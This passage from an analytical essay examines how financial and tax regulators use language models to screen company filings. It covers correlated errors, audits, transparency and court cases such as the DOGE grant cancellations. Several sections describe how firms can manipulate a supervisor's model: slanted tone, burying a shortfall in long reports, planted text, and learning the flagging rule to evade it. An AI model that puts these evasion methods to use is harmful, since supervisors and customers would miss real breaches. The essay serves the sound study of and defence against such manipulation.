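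The authority in the example would take two and a half years to accumulate a hundred breaches, and its estimate would still be rough. Because it would have only 20 misses by the first model to examine, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75. Kohli found that the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, but the models in that study got about a third of them wrong. A tool that missed 10% of breaches would have to check more than 600 breaches to make as many errors. Authorities that receive similar filings could pool their cases, or plant more breaches.

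When all the checkers miss a supposed breach, an examiner new to the case should reread the report, because the reference answer may be wrong. The authority should also calculate the correlation between the checkers' errors separately for groups such as scanned reports and small companies. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, a group of judges with a shared weakness failed together on certain items, yet the correlation across the whole panel fell. The panel's apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while its majority decisions became less reliable.

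An authority with no known breaches to test against might estimate how many remain from the overlap between two models' findings, but the estimate will be too low if the models tend to miss the same breaches. Ecologists use this method to estimate a fish population from the number of marked fish that turn up in a second catch. Here, the authority would multiply the two models' totals and divide by the number of breaches that both found. If each model finds 30 of 40 breaches and their errors are unrelated, both will find about 22 or 23, and the estimate will be close to 40. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will find 27, and the estimate will be 33. Together the models will have found 33 different breaches, so the authority would conclude that none were left when there were still seven.

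## Whether regulated firms write their filings for the machine

A company that knows which breaches a regulator's language models tend to miss can word its filings so that they miss its own. Most documents that people give to language models don't carry this risk, but regulated companies write much of what their supervisors read, and they benefit when a breach goes unnoticed. A tool that finds 75% of the breaches in last year's filings may therefore find fewer next year, even if the tool and the companies' conduct stay the same.

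**Strategic filing** means wording or arranging a filing to influence how a human or machine reader assesses it. Some of it is harmless or even useful. Suppose the customer funds held by a payment company were £2.1 million short on 14 March, and the company made up the difference two days later. The company could deal with this in five ways in its annual return to the regulator.

| Approach | What the return contains | Likely position under the rules |
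|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A labelled table giving the amount and both dates | Lawful, and helpful to every reader |
| Favourable tone | The amount and dates, described as "a brief timing difference that our strong controls resolved" | Usually lawful |
| Omission | Year-end balances only | A breach if companies must report shortfalls |
| Burying | One plain sentence on page 212 of 300 | Hard to penalise, because the fact is there |
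| Deceit | A statement that customers' money was safe all year | Unlawful |

Tone is the hardest of these to assess. *JANUS* (2026), a method for measuring slant in text written by language models, counts a sentence as slanted if it plays up a good fact, softens a bad one, adds reassurance or hedges adverse evidence. Such a sentence can still be true. Text planted in a document can also mislead a model that reads it, though *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring tools, found that careful system design makes this much less likely.

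### What companies did when investors' software began reading

The best evidence that companies write for machines comes from the American stock market. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, studied about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports that public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2003 and 2016. They used the SEC's download records to find out which companies could expect software to read their reports. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day or belonged to a known web crawler. They based a company's expected machine readership on the average number of machine downloads its reports received in the first week after release, over the previous four quarters.

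Machine downloads of filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were hedge funds that rely on computer analysis, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

Companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. The researchers scored each report on five features, including how easily a program could separate tables from text, extract numbers and recognise column headings. When expected machine readership was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, the score was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by other visitors made no measurable difference. This would help supervisors too, since a tool that reads a table correctly is less likely to miss a shortfall in it.

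The changes in wording are more worrying. Researchers had long measured the tone of company reports with a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words for financial documents, which became the leading list for investors' software. If companies were writing for that software, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the newly listed words after 2011, without a similar change in their use of the Harvard words.

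Companies did change their wording after 2011. Until then, those in the top and bottom thirds for machine readership had followed parallel trends in their use of the two lists. Afterwards, each additional standard deviation of machine readership went with a further fall of about 0.1 listed words per 100, compared with an average of 1.63. Use of the Harvard words did not fall and may have risen slightly, so some writers may have been swapping one negative word for another. The words that declined most, each by between 10% and 35%, included "restatement", "misstatement", "omitted" and "alleged", all of which a securities supervisor would want to notice.

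The result held when the researchers allowed for restated accounts, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. This is some evidence against the possibility that companies just had less bad news as they recovered from the financial crisis. The researchers also found a similar pattern after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. Companies whose shareholders had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that a financial version of BERT classified as negative.

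The effect on words is modest, about one word in a thousand, and readership is measured indirectly. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) points out that a download record does not identify who ultimately used the report or what they decided. The same paper cites newer work by Engel (2026), which links how companies tag their filings for software to how many of their investors use AI.

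For supervision, the age of the software matters more. A program that counts listed words will miss a "restatement" that the company calls "a revision of previously published accounts", but a current language model will usually recognise it, so companies would need subtler methods to influence the model. Companies were also trying to please investors rather than avoid a regulator's questions. Still, SEC staff read these reports too, so wording that a company chose for hedge funds could accidentally affect a supervisor's tool.

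### No documented case against a supervisor's model

There is no documented case of a regulated firm wording a filing to influence a supervisor's language model. In February 2025, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues wrote in *Judging It, Washing It* that even the use of language models for greenwashing (making a company look more environmentally friendly than it is) was "not yet reported in the wild".

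A lack of known cases is only weak evidence that firms don't write filings to mislead regulators' language models. A filing that misled a tool would look clean, and an authority that opened only flagged filings would miss it. But firms have also had little reason to try, since few authorities have built their procedures around a language model. That may change as firms' lawyers follow what regulators publish. In *How Regulator AI Use Could Affect Businesses* (July 2026), the law firm CMS told its clients that regulators can now monitor many more businesses, and that a low profile no longer means a low risk. It advised them to copy the regulators' careful testing rather than try to outwit their tools.

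Companies use language models to write. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that models had written or altered about 15% of corporate press releases on two distribution services. The method gave false readings of 2% to 3% for releases from before ChatGPT. Most companies that used models were probably trying to save time, but a model can also supply a favourable tone on request. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a model wrote 480 reports on sets of data, some after a neutral request and others after a slanted one. The slant changed the tone of the reports far more often than their factual claims. Requests to find support for a result changed the tone only where the data were ambiguous, and a supervisor most needs a neutral account in those cases.

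### Whether tone changes a model's verdict

The clearest test comes from medicine, and it is close to a drug regulator's work. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 summaries of cancer trials. In each trial, the treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measures, but the summary's authors had made it sound better than it was. Medical researchers had earlier written a neutral version of each summary, of about the same length. Twenty-two language models then rated how beneficial each treatment was likely to be, from 0 to 10.

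On average, the models rated treatments 3.38 points higher when they read the flattering version, compared with 0.71 points for human experts. Even models that could tell flattering versions from neutral ones more than 80% of the time, when asked directly, were swayed more than the experts, so part of the problem was that they hadn't been asked to check for exaggeration. When the researchers told them to do so before giving a rating, the difference fell to 1.14 points. On a second set of 150 summaries from other fields, the difference without this instruction was smaller, at 1.99 points, and the instruction helped less.

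These models date from 2024 or earlier. Tone also does not explain the whole difference, because one of the neutral versions reported death rates and another measure of treatment failure, which the original had left out. The test therefore combined favourable tone with omission, as a real filing might. The exaggeration remained when models rewrote the trial reports in plain language, which matters for officials who read only summaries.

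Chuang and colleagues tested the same thing on climate reports. They took answers about emissions targets from 100 European companies that were not on the "A List" of leaders published by CDP, a body that collects climate disclosures. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rewrote each answer to make the company look greener. The same model then rated each rewritten answer out of five and compared it with other companies' answers.

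| Instructions for rewriting | Average rating out of 5 | Average score in comparisons, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2.96 | 48.2 |
| Keep the facts and the length | 3.20 | 50.8 |
| Keep the facts | 3.52 | 58.7 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 61.8 |

When the model rewrote without limits, it turned plans into achievements. One company had a target of using 25% less refrigeration gas, and the new version added that it had already achieved a 10% cut. Even versions meant to keep the facts sometimes included invented ones, so tone and length do not fully explain the rise to 3.52. The first rewritten version, with both limits, is the fairest test of tone, and it gained only about a quarter of a point. The judge may also have favoured its own writing, a bias that Pagan and colleagues measured in job applications.

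Small gains can still matter to a regulator that uses scores to choose which companies to examine. When the model had to keep the facts but could make the text longer, the ratings of these ordinary companies became almost indistinguishable from those of the A List companies. Comparing companies with each other separated the two groups better than rating each one alone, but it takes many more runs of the model.

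*Framing Matters* (2026) reviews research in which models answered differently when only the wording changed, and finds that existing remedies work only partly or only in some settings. A regulator can avoid some of the problem by asking the model for facts instead of impressions. In *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose that links each sustainability topic in a company's report to the action the company describes. A tool that reads payment companies' filings could similarly extract "repaid £2.1 million on 16 March" and ignore "committed to protecting our customers".

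### Burying a fact in a long filing

American companies' annual reports became about five times as long between 2005 and 2017, according to research that Cao and colleagues cite. Much of the extra text may have innocent causes, such as new rules or cautious lawyers, but it can still change a model's assessment of a report.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) added one serious risk, such as a large settlement payment, to a filing from each of 12 American companies and asked a model whether an investor should sell the shares. In a filing of about 1,500 words, the risk raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The researchers then lengthened the filings with unrelated text in the same style, leaving the information about the company unchanged. Somewhere between about 6,000 and 24,000 words, the effect became too small to distinguish from that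 of adding a neutral paragraph. Even at about 96,000 words, the model could still state the details of the risk for all 12 companies when asked.

The same thing happened with 20 real annual reports. The model found the important passage every time, but removing that passage from the complete report hardly changed the model's recommendation. More capable models remained sensitive to the passage in longer texts, and the largest openly available model was still sensitive to it in full-length reports.

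A regulator could easily miss this problem in testing. If it tests only whether the tool can tell that a filing mentions a shortfall, the tool will score well, even though the shortfall may not affect the compliance rating used to decide whether an examiner opens the file.

Some common designs made the problem worse. When software split the filing into parts and had the model summarise each one before judging the whole, the risk no longer affected the judgment, even in the shortest filings, because the summaries left it out. The tool in Prenio's survey that summarises payment companies' assurance reports and then rates them has a similar design, so its builders should test for this. Giving the model more time to reason did not help. Liu and Liu got much better results when the model first extracted the relevant facts in a set format and placed them next to the final question. The effect of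 the risk at full length then rose to 8.5 percentage points.

The draft is preliminary, and the extra text was ordinary filler, not written to distract a model. The remedy also requires the regulator to know which facts to ask for. A company with an unfamiliar kind of problem could still mention it once, in the middle of a long report, and hope the tool gives it little weight.

The volume of mentions can make a simple count err in the opposite direction. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that passages about AI in SEC filings grew about sixfold from 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, while passages about AI in actual use grew only about threefold. A tool that counted all mentions of AI would greatly overstate the growth in companies' reported use.

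### How a screening rule loses its value

Computer scientists call it strategic classification when people change what they submit because they know how a system will classify it. In supervision, it can be described as a repeated game. The regulator chooses a rule for deciding which filings to examine, companies file, and the regulator questions the companies whose filings it flags. Companies and their advisers then compare who was questioned, work out part of the rule, and write the next year's filings accordingly.

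In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 companies are in breach each year, and the tool flags 30 of them along with 20 sound companies. Suppose a third of the guilty companies it would have caught each year learn to word their filings so that the tool doesn't flag them.

| Year | Breaches flagged | Total flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
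| 3 | 13 | 33 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 9 | 29 | 22% | 31% |

By the fourth year the number of flags has fallen by more than 40%, and a manager might announce that companies have become more compliant. Staff might notice that a larger share of the flags are false alarms but blame the software.

Real companies may learn faster or slower than this. Under the Mills Review's plan, the FCA's AI agents would exchange messages with firms' agents. This could speed up learning, since a firm's agent might find out in a day of questions what its lawyers would have needed years of letters to learn. In the stock market, Cao and colleagues found that the listed negative words became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011. This is consistent with the game, although such signals often weaken after publication because more investors trade on them.

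A falling number of flags is good news if companies are fixing their problems rather than just rewording their filings. The regulator should therefore prefer rules that a company can satisfy only by behaving better. It also needs to check companies the tool didn't flag, to see which of the two they are doing.

### What penalties and outside checks change

Companies don't reword everything, because rewording carries risks. Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise money cut the listed words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. A regulator can also make misleading wording riskier by penalizing it, but only if the regulator has some chance of detecting it.

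Suppose a breach costs a company £1 million if the regulator finds it, and the tool finds 75% of plainly worded breaches. For £20,000, a lawyer can write a misleading version that the tool never flags. The last column below gives the smallest extra fine for misleading the regulator that would make this version cost the company more, on average, than plain wording. It assumes that a full examination always finds the breach and that the regulator then always imposes the extra fine.

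| Additional check | Chance of finding a plainly worded breach | Chance of finding a disguised breach | Extra fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | No fine is enough |
| Full examination of a random 10% of companies | 77.5% | 10% | £6.55 million |
| Comparison with banks' records, which finds half of all breaches | 87.5% | 50% | £710,000 |
| Both | 88.75% | 55% | About £580,000 |

Comparing filings with data that the company doesn't write makes the biggest difference here, because the comparison covers every company and doesn't depend on wording. Random examinations are still necessary because such data isn't available for everything. For example, no bank record can show whether a recovery plan would work.

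Mills proposes that the FCA's tools should analyse transactions and order books across markets, and combine complaints and prices from many firms. This would help, but the plan also relies on firms to supply timely, structured data about their own results. Firms could falsify these figures too, although a false figure is easier to disprove than reassuring wording and riskier to submit.

A regulator can hardly fine a company for its tone, such as calling a shortfall "a brief timing difference", if the return gives the amount and the dates. It can make omissions harder by changing the form. If the return includes the question "Was customers' money ever short during the year, and if so by how much?", a company that had a shortfall in March has to disclose it, leave a conspicuous blank or lie.

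### How much of the rule to publish

Companies would learn the rule more slowly if it were kept secret. With only 50 flags among 1,000 companies, a company that receives a letter can infer little from it. But the same law firms and consultants advise many companies and can pool what they see, so secrecy favors companies that can afford well-connected advisers.

Keeping the instructions secret also conflicts with a regulator's duty to explain how it makes decisions. A company that can't find out why the tool flagged it can't show that the tool misread a table. The public has a reasonable claim to know which judgements a regulator has delegated to software, and secrecy may hide a bad rule. But publishing the full instructions would let a dishonest company keep rewriting its return until a copy of the tool passed it.

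A regulator can separate the two kinds of information by asking whether a company could use a given detail to get a better result without behaving better. If companies learn that a tool checks whether each return states the largest shortfall, more of them will state it. But publishing that the tool gives higher marks for a confident tone will only make returns sound more confident, and the regulator should replace that rule whether or not it is published.

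An authority should publish which filings its tools read, what facts they look for, who makes the final decision and how often the tools are wrong. It can announce that it fully examines a random 10% of companies, since knowing this doesn't help anyone avoid selection. It has good reason to withhold the exact instructions, the thresholds for flagging a filing and the documents it tests the tools on. A company that receives a question should see the passages that prompted it, even though this reveals a little of the flagging rule.

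The authority could also publish old instructions when it replaces a model, so that outsiders could test them on past filings. Companies would learn something about the new instructions if they resembled the old ones. The authority could watch for companies adapting their filings, much as Cao and colleagues did with the 2011 word list, by checking whether the features its tool looks for suddenly become rarer after each release.

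## Whether auditors, courts and legislators can check the regulator

The public learned how badly the model had done in ASIC's 2024 summarising trial only because senators asked.

ASIC officials described the trial to an Australian Senate committee on 21 May 2024, three months after it ended. They took a question on notice, promising a written answer, and supplied the results after Senator David Shoebridge and an independent senator pressed them, according to Riotact (2024). The answer is dated 5 July and became public some weeks later.

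The answer was much more useful than the hearing. IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reported that officials had told senators about a blind comparison of "50-odd summaries". The published marks came from five submissions. The draft AWS report released with the answer also contradicted the chair's assurance that the model hadn't been misleading. Senators who relied on the hearing alone would have thought the test was about ten times as large as it was and the model's faults milder.

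Shoebridge told Information Age that agencies should disclose such trials routinely, without waiting for a committee to ask. Legislators can demand documents, but only about tools they have heard of. Parliamentary scrutiny is also slow. The committee reported in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) responded in March 2026, two years after the trial, by which time the trial's model, Llama 2, was outdated.

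### What audit offices have examined

Auditors can inspect an agency without waiting for a tip. The Australian National Audit Office (2025) examined the use of AI at the country's tax office. Like a supervisor, the tax office uses AI to look for non-compliance in what people and companies submit. It had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024, and 74% of them lacked completed ethics assessments that its own rules required. For the 14 models introduced since July 2023, the auditors found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring, and they found gaps in the records of who had decided what.

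The tax office monitored some models that deal with claims for work expenses. But it did not report a baseline, so a reader could not tell whether the models had improved on what came before. It accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have a monitoring system for all its models by December 2026.

These findings are valuable, and the tax office might not have volunteered them. But the auditors checked whether the tax office was monitoring its models, and did not measure how many bad claims the models let through. Caralee McLiesh, the Auditor-General, wrote that the audit office would concentrate on governance while it built the skills to test how AI tools work in practice. Until the audit office has those skills, an agency with complete paperwork could pass an audit of its governance even if its tool missed a quarter of all breaches.

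The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed AI at seven financial regulators in a May 2025 report. Its staff read the regulators' policies and lists of AI tools and interviewed officials, who said their agencies were not using generative AI for supervision or market oversight. One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had not published its 2024 list when the audit ended, so GAO used information from that regulator's officials and warned that its count might be incomplete. GAO's one recommendation to a regulator was about guidance on the models that credit unions use, not about the regulators' own tools.

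The review describes the position in December 2024, and regulators' use of AI has advanced since then. ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, reports that generative AI has gone from experiments to operational use, including support for supervisory analysis. A similar audit today would have more to examine, but interviews and policies still wouldn't reveal a shortfall that a model had missed deep in a long document.

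### Lists of tools, and what they leave out

An auditor or a journalist who wants to test a tool first has to know it exists. US agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' early inventories, which covered the 2022 fiscal year. Two of the inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Some agencies still struggle to list the AI they use. The US Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. Its officials told GAO (2026) that they couldn't determine why earlier inventories had not appeared, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies audited in the Australian state of New South Wales kept an AI register, but only four recorded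 the AI they had formally assessed.

Britain has a standard template for describing such tools and a public website that holds the completed records. The UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) sets out central government's duty to complete these records, which the wider public sector is only encouraged to do. The duty depends partly on whether a tool affects decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The UK Government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives as examples a model that scores people for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website.

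It is less clear whether a tool that ranks payment companies' assurance reports meets these tests. A regulator could argue that it only helps staff to organise their reading, even though a company with a good rating may go unexamined for years. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions where publication would harm law enforcement or help people to game the tool, and these could easily apply to surveillance tools.

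Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to locate or told readers little (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). ASIC's statement is on its website, but it lists types of use, such as "analytics for insights", rather than individual tools, and its register of tools is internal. At the 2024 hearing, an ASIC official put the number of machine-learning algorithms at about 20, FST Media reported. ASIC also warns that it may not disclose AI used in surveillance and enforcement. It has a fair reason, since wrongdoers could benefit from the details, but this is also the work in which a missed case does the most harm.

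### A tax authority that would neither confirm nor deny

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), was more secretive. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC how the team that checks claims for this relief used language models. He also asked for any studies of the models' accuracy and for the rules on human oversight. HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. In September 2024 it instead refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, agreed with HMRC that this uncertainty would deter fraud.

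In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal disagreed. HMRC had produced no evidence that an answer would help fraudsters, and the panel thought HMRC's silence was doing harm, because honest companies distrusted the letters they received and were giving up on claims. Nobody attended the hearing to challenge Elsbury. His evidence of AI in the letters included American spellings and em dashes, which is weak because many people use both. His stronger point was that some letters did not match the facts of the claim.

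A regulator may still have good reason to keep its flagging rules secret. The tribunal ordered HMRC only to say what information it held and either release it or give grounds for refusing. After almost 20 months, Elsbury had won the right to a proper reply but still had no accuracy figures.

### What a court can bring to light

Courts usually ask whether an agency had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant facts and gave reasons that support the result, rather than whether it made the best decision. Reasons let the person affected find a mistake and let a judge test the decision against the evidence. A sentence that a model wrote after the decision, and that no official relied on, would not be a reason in this sense.

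The law also limits who may decide. If a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official can take advice from staff or software but can't approve their recommendations without considering them. In 2018 an Australian appeal court held in *Pintarich* that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

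The most detailed judgment on an agency's use of a language model concerns grants rather than supervision. In May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled against the US government's cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million (*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon 2026). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had looked for projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One staff member, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define the term, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

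ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, explaining that they shed light on Jewish thought. Fox put these answers into the lists sent to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had produced them. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

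All this became public through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the material came out two months before the judgment. No audit office or register described so far has produced anything as specific as the exact prompt together with the wrong answers.

However, the government lost because it had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE's staff had no legal authority over the grants. It would have lost even if the model had classified every project correctly. The judgment is still a warning to agencies that hope to blame their software. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and said that its use excused nothing, in a passage that Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More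 Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes.

A case from India is closer to supervision, and there the mistakes did matter. A tax officer rejected a company's purchases, saying its supplier had not answered an official notice, but the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents. The officer also cited court decisions that did not exist. In *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC*, the Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment in October 2025 and held that officials must not rely on AI results without checking them. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* reported that the court sent the case back to the tax officer for reconsideration.

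The US health department has also cited invented sources. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports a ruling over studies cited in the department's invitations to apply for grants, and attributes the fake ones to AI.

### Nobody appeals against a missed case

In each of these lawsuits, someone had a strong reason to look for the mistake. KMG Wires faced a tax demand, knew its supplier had replied, and could search for the cases the officer cited. The scholars had lost their grants and could see that a project about plastics had nothing to do with diversity.

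In the example of 1,000 assurance reports, the regulator will contact the 20 companies that the tool wrongly flags, and they can point to the paragraph that clears them. The regulator sends no letter about a company that the tool wrongly passes. That company's customers may learn of the missing money only when the company fails, and they will probably never learn that a model had rated it compliant.

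Customers who did find out would have a weak legal position. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, US courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In Britain, the FCA is generally immune from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. Such rules make sense because a regulator can't pursue everyone and shouldn't have to defend every choice in court. But they leave the review of missed cases largely to auditors, legislators and public inquiries.

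This could make a tool worse over time. Suppose the regulator raises the threshold for a flag, which cuts false alarms from 20 to 8 but increases missed cases from 10 to 16. Fewer companies complain or sue, and judges see better decisions in the cases that still reach them. Everything outsiders can observe has improved, but the tool now misses six more companies that are in breach.

Seatbelt cameras in New South Wales, which use image recognition rather than a language model, show the imbalance in an extreme form. At least three people review every potential offence before a driver receives a penalty, according to IDM. No one sees most of the other images, and the system promptly deletes those in which it finds no offence. The reviews protect drivers from unfair fines, and the deletion protects their privacy but also destroys the evidence of any offences the cameras missed. The state could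 have people check a small random sample before deletion, with faces and number plates blurred.

### The records an outside checker would need

Suppose a payment company collapses, and an inquiry finds that its last assurance report mentioned a £2.1 million shortfall in a footnote. The regulator's tool had rated the company compliant. To find out why, the inquiry would need records from the day the tool processed the report.

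| Record | What the inquiry could learn |
|---|---|
| The original report and the text that the model received | Whether character recognition dropped the footnote |
| The model's exact version and settings, and any rules it retrieved | Whether the supplier had changed the model since the last test |
| The full prompt | Whether the instructions asked about shortfalls |
| The complete output | Whether the model left out the shortfall, or mentioned it and still rated the company compliant |
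| The official's changes and the time of each | Whether anyone opened the report or questioned the rating |
| Results of random checks on unflagged reports | Whether the tool had missed similar problems elsewhere |

The regulator has to save the output when the tool produces it, because running the tool again may give a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. In the humanities case, the spreadsheets held each description beside ChatGPT's explanation, so a judge with no technical training could easily see the mistakes. If DOGE had kept only the final list of cancelled grants, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show how the list was made.

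Most of these records help to explain mistakes already found. Only the random checks can reveal missed cases that nobody suspects, so an auditor who wants to know a tool's recall should ask for those results first. The auditor should also test the checks themselves, since staff who hurry through 100 reports that look sound may miss breaches. One way is to slip in five reports with known breaches and see how many the staff find.

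### What the records cost, and who may see them

Storing the records costs little. If each assurance report and its records take up 20 megabytes, a year's reports for 1,000 companies would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Market surveillance involves far more data, so it would make sense to keep full records only for the flags and a random sample of everything else.

Staff time costs far more. If each report takes a day, checking 100 unflagged reports a year would occupy one examiner for about five months. A regulator that can't spare an examiner for that long won't be able to say with any confidence how much its tool misses, and legislators who want to know should fund the check.

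Secrecy rules for auditors can deal with confidentiality, but regulators also worry, though they are less likely to say so, that fuller records give a penalised company more to attack. If an official changed "compliant" to "partly compliant" after 40 minutes, the company's lawyers will ask why, even if the official was right. Fox and his colleague had sorted grants under headings such as "Craziest Grants", and those words appeared in the judgment, so officials who read it may decide to write less down.

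Legislators could reduce that temptation by making the records compulsory, so that missing records would count against the regulator. An audit office could see all of them, and a company could see the passages, output and official's reasons that concern its own filing. The law would have to apply before a regulator starts using a tool, because an inquiry cannot recover outputs that the regulator did not save.
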